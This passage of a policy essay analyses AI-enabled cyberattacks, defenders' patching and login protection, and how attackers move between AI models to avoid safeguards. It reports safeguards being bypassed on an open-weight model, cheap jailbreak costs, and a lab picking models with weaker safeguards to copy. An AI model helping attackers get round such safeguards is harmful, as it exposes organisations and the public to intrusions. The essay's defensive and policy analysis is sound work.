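The NCSC's finding is encouraging, but it covers only attacks the agency knows about. Attackers who can find easy victims have little reason to try anything harder. If most organizations fixed the common weaknesses, some attackers would give up and others would look for less familiar weaknesses. AISI's results suggest that the best models could help with that search. A week after its finding, the NCSC responded to those results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

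### Fixing flaws and protecting logins

If attackers use only a few software flaws, defenders who can identify those flaws can fix them first. For example, if researchers record 100,000 flaws in a year and attackers exploit 1.4% of them, defenders would have 1,400 to fix urgently.

But 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is still 1,400. If the number of recorded flaws doubled and the percentage stayed the same, attackers would exploit twice as many. Defenders also cannot know for certain which flaws attackers will exploit, and an attacker may need only one that a company has left unfixed.

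The volume of fixes is already a burden. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, a core part of many computer systems, had received fixes for more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The NCSC reported a marked rise three weeks later.

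Installing fixes can also disrupt the systems they protect. Johnson writes that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have contributed to recent outages in the United States. A hospital remains exposed while it tests a fix, but installing the fix immediately risks breaking equipment its staff need. AI can help find and fix flaws, but someone still has to decide whether to test a fix first or install it right away.

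Patching does little against an intruder with a valid password. Anthropic says most of the intrusions it linked to ShinyHunters began with stolen login details. Even the Chinese-speaking group that searched for unknown flaws sometimes got in with weak or stolen passwords. Hardware passkeys and short-lived keys may help more against these attacks than software updates.

Strong login protection is not enough by itself. GTG-20006's main method was to abuse genuine sign-in systems to gain access to email accounts, so a company also has to check which devices have access and limit what each user can reach, since those limits still constrain an intruder who gets in.

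Automated defenses could respond faster, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC says they are not yet mature enough to rely on. A mistake by a defender's AI could shut down a system that the company depends on, while an attacker's AI can make many mistakes and try again.

### Restricting attackers or fixing targets

AI companies can also refuse to help with intrusions. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks some activities, including ransomware development and mass data theft, and sends defenders who need riskier capabilities through its verification program. Its September report found no malicious cyber operations using its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards may have deterred or stopped attackers, but Anthropic could also have missed some operations.

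The number of victims each attacker can handle determines whether it helps more to restrict attackers or to fix their targets. Suppose 100 attackers are looking for victims among 10,000 organizations with the same weakness. They can easily find the vulnerable ones and do not attack the same organization twice. The table shows how many organizations they would break into.

| Victims each attacker can handle | No action | Stop 90% of attackers | Fix 90% of organizations |
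|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

When each attacker can handle only a few victims, fixing a weakness at most organizations sends attackers to the rest, so stopping attackers prevents far more harm. When AI lets each attacker reach every target, fixing the weakness becomes much more valuable, because even if 90 of 100 attackers are stopped, the remaining ten can do as much damage as all 100.

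Real attackers fall between these extremes. Criminals may break into many companies quickly but still need time to sort through stolen data and negotiate payments. Their capacity for this work is growing: Anthropic describes a breach in which AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting data belonging to about 200 of a software company's customers. Spies want particular targets, so a fix at one of those targets is valuable even if thousands of other organizations remain vulnerable.

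The example also suggests that preventing a model from running attacks on hundreds of organizations is more useful than refusing to explain a well-known flaw, which accomplishes little if attackers can read about it elsewhere. This restriction limits how many victims each attacker can handle, which makes every other defense more effective. Guru and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the espionage campaign that received the maximum risk score. Anthropic is developing ways to detect models that carry out many stages of an attack with little human input.

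Restrictions on models also protect organizations that cannot protect themselves. A small clinic may have nobody to install updates or review its logins, so security advice does not help it. But a restriction protects the clinic only from attackers who depend on that model, whereas fixing a software flaw prevents attackers from exploiting it with any model.

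## When attackers move to other models

The main objection to safeguards run by one AI company is that an attacker can switch to another model. Another company may be less strict, and anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it without the developer's oversight. If the substitute is as good and takes minutes to find, a refusal or a ban achieves very little.

How much moving to another model undermines a safeguard depends on what the attacker loses by moving. The new provider can still ban an attacker who switches companies, and an attacker who divides the work among several models leaves evidence with each provider. An attacker who runs a model privately has no provider watching.

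### Going to a less guarded company

The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of leading US models before it released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first targeted Claude Fable but gave up because the model's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. It then copied another US company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these two models specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker.

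The safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu still found another strong model to copy from. It is unclear how much the copying contributed to GLM-5.3, because Zhipu also trained the model by having it practice cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in presenting its safeguards as the strictest.

One of the substitute models was Anthropic's own. If a company guards its newest model but leaves a capable older one less protected, attackers can switch to the older one without changing providers. The company can fix this by updating or retiring the older model, which is much easier than persuading a competitor to be stricter. A weak older model matters less. For example, the bird flu researcher who could use only Anthropic's weakest models got mostly clerical help.

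When attackers can choose among companies' models, their costs depend on the least protected model that is good enough for their purpose, just as spammers' costs depended on the cheapest domain name. FAR.AI's estimates for developing a jailbreak ranged from $58 to more than $14,000. An attacker who can use either model pays $58, however much the stricter company spends on safeguards. The life-sciences platform that automatically sent refused requests to another model let its customers switch without any effort.

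### Using several models in one operation

Some attackers use several models from the start. In October 2025, OpenAI described a likely Russian propaganda operation that had returned after an earlier ban. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Another group, which wrote in Chinese, used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group automated its work this way.

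How much one company can disrupt such an operation depends on what the operation uses its model for. To replace Claude, the dating-app studio would have needed another model that could keep thousands of conversations going, but it could probably have replaced its image editor easily.

Companies can also recognize attackers who use more than one service. Anthropic exposed a propaganda operation in 2025, and OpenAI linked the operation to an actor it had disrupted a year earlier, crediting Anthropic's detailed report. The actor may have been using both companies' models all along, so the link doesn't prove that OpenAI's ban drove it to Claude.

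### Running a model privately

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

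Zhipu added several protections to GLM-5.3, including systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that critics worry these protections become harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the model's safeguards in 64–100% of their tests, using simple methods that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but NIST, a US government agency, had similar concerns about the previous version, GLM-5.2. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of US models.

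Private models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far as Claude.

Hardware is still an obstacle for some attackers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop. Most people would have to rent servers, and the rental company could cut them off, though it would usually know much less about their work than an AI provider does. This obstacle may not last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI within a year.

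One account of this kind of private use comes from the ChatGPT user whose campaign against Japan's prime minister went ahead despite a refusal. According to the user's reports, teams in one province had experimented with models including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own systems. OpenAI could not confirm this.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run AI agents could transform cybercrime because they help with many tasks at once. On this view, a restricted model matters less than a somewhat weaker one that criminals can use unobserved.

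### How far open-weight models are behind

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on a simulated company network it matched one released almost seven months earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the average gap across all kinds of tasks was four months in early 2026.

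Estimates of how far open models lag depend greatly on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, even unintentionally, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

GLM-5.3's results vary in the same way. Axios reported that it beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. But in tests by the security company Irregular, it completed only 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

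Not every prominent Chinese model is this close. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the subject of NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), scored 32.2% overall, while top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But an attacker needs only one good open model, so the strongest open model matters more than the average.

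Large advances can also spread quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access because the model could build sophisticated attacks on its own. Fasano and colleagues judged GLM-5.3 similarly capable about five months later. If the same lag applied to the models that took over AISI's hardened network in December, an open model might match them around the middle of 2027. AISI says it is uncertain how the gap will change.

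### How many attackers move

Criminologists have studied whether blocking crime in one place simply moves it to another. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. Crime moved, for example to another area or type of target, in 26% of the 574 observations in these evaluations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or for targets that the measure did not cover. An overall comparison, possible for 13 studies, suggested that when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the area where the measure was used.

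These findings count against the assumption that attackers always move, but they probably understate how readily attackers would switch AI models. A burglar who changes neighborhoods has to learn new streets and may be more conspicuous there, whereas an attacker can switch models in minutes. Cybercrime is a closer comparison, and there the outcome depended on how well the substitute worked. Spammers who lost cheap Chinese domain names moved to Russian ones with no drop in spam, but when vDOS, a service that sold denial-of-service attacks, lost PayPal, Bitcoin replaced only about half of the lost income.

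How much a safeguard helps depends on both how many attackers switch to another model and how useful that model is to them. Suppose 100 attackers each have a 10% chance of success with the best model, so 10 succeed on average. The company blocks them all, and 70 switch to another model while 30 give up. If the other model is just as useful, an average of 7 succeed. If it gives them only a 5% chance, the average falls to 3.5. A safeguard on the most capable model can therefore be worthwhile even when many attackers switch, but its value shrinks as the alternatives improve.

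### What a delay of some months is worth

Delaying attackers' access to a capability helps most if defenders use the time. Suppose attackers with a new model could break into 100 organizations in the first month, and defenders fix a tenth of the remaining weaknesses every month. The break-ins would fall to 90 in the second month and 81 in the third, and would eventually total about 1,000. If attackers get the model five months late while defenders keep working, they miss the first 410. In general:

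Share of break-ins prevented = 1 − (1 − f)ᵈ

Here f is the share of remaining weaknesses that defenders fix each month, and d is the delay in months. With f at 10%, a five-month delay prevents 41% of the break-ins. With f at 2%, it prevents only about 10%. If defenders fix nothing, the delay postpones the harm without preventing any of it. This formula applies only if defenders know what to fix before attackers arrive, which is why giving defenders early access to the model matters.

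Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. The defenders made substantial use of the time, but users are protected from a flaw only after someone fixes it and they install the fix.

Zhipu also gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, but delayed the public release of the weights by only two weeks. In the example with f at 10%, a two-week delay would prevent about 5% of the break-ins.

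### Nonproliferation or resilience

People who worry about misuse disagree about whether to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading or to prepare for their arrival. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner responds to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy of tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards into AI systems. She agrees that terrorists could use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, but doubts that anyone could keep it from them indefinitely.

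Toner's main argument is that building the best model keeps getting more expensive, while reproducing any particular level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. A terrorist who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough for the job. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Governments could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to monitor anyone with enough soil. She expects permanent controls on AI to become similarly invasive and ineffective.

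Toner proposes using the period before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to make society more resilient. Her examples include helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security, screening DNA orders, detecting disease outbreaks earlier and preparing to make vaccines quickly. She also supports better forecasts of which capabilities are coming, and limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new models private for a while.

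The strongest reply is that some defenders cannot adapt in the time available. According to Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Preparing for a new pandemic threat may take years. If a single attack could kill millions of people, keeping the capability away from even some potential attackers for another year could matter a great deal. A company that has been too cautious can also release the model later, but it cannot undo a mistaken release.

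Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the changes too difficult, to avoid catastrophic attacks, and says she would not like society's chances if several threats arrived at once. A gap of four to seven months makes that concern more serious. It also supports her doubts about permanent restrictions, because a US company's decision to withhold a model did not stop a Chinese company from releasing one with similar abilities.

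Restrictions also affect defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu argued small security teams and developers of open-source software should have powerful defensive tools too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web. Trusted access can give defenders such tools without making them available to everyone, but it leaves out people who cannot meet the requirements.

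There is little public evidence so far of serious harm from GLM-5.3. The researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it by October 6, more than a month after its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But the absence of attributed attacks is mild reassurance at best, because investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran privately, and the NCSC later reported a rise in attacks that used cheap open models, among other tools.

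The two sides disagree less about what to do next than about how long restrictions can last. The case for restricting access is strongest in biology, where defenses take longest to build and one attack could be catastrophic. It is weaker for common cyberattacks, which organizations can often prevent with known measures. But most estimates of the gap cover cyber or general ability, and AISI warns against applying its figures to other fields, so these estimates do not show how much time there is to build defenses in biology.

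### Which safeguards still work after a move

Moving to another model avoids some safeguards completely and leaves others in place.

| Safeguard | After a move to another company | With a privately run model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Depends on the new company | Often removable |
| Bans and identity checks | Start again unless companies share information | None by the developer |
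| Monitoring over time | New company sees only part of the history | None by the developer |
| Bank and payment controls on victims' money | Still work | Still work |
| DNA suppliers' checks | Still work | Still work |
| Removal by social media platforms and app stores | Still works | Still works |
| Software fixes and login protection | Still work | Still work |

AI can weaken the last four, but changing models does not by itself get an attacker past a bank's freeze or into a system that no longer has the flaw.

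Patching has become more urgent because attackers can use open models to turn published fixes into working attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this with security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A fix still protects everyone who has installed it, but publishing it before delivering it to users now gives attackers a cheap way to exploit the flaw in the meantime. Developers can reduce this risk by shortening the time between the two steps.
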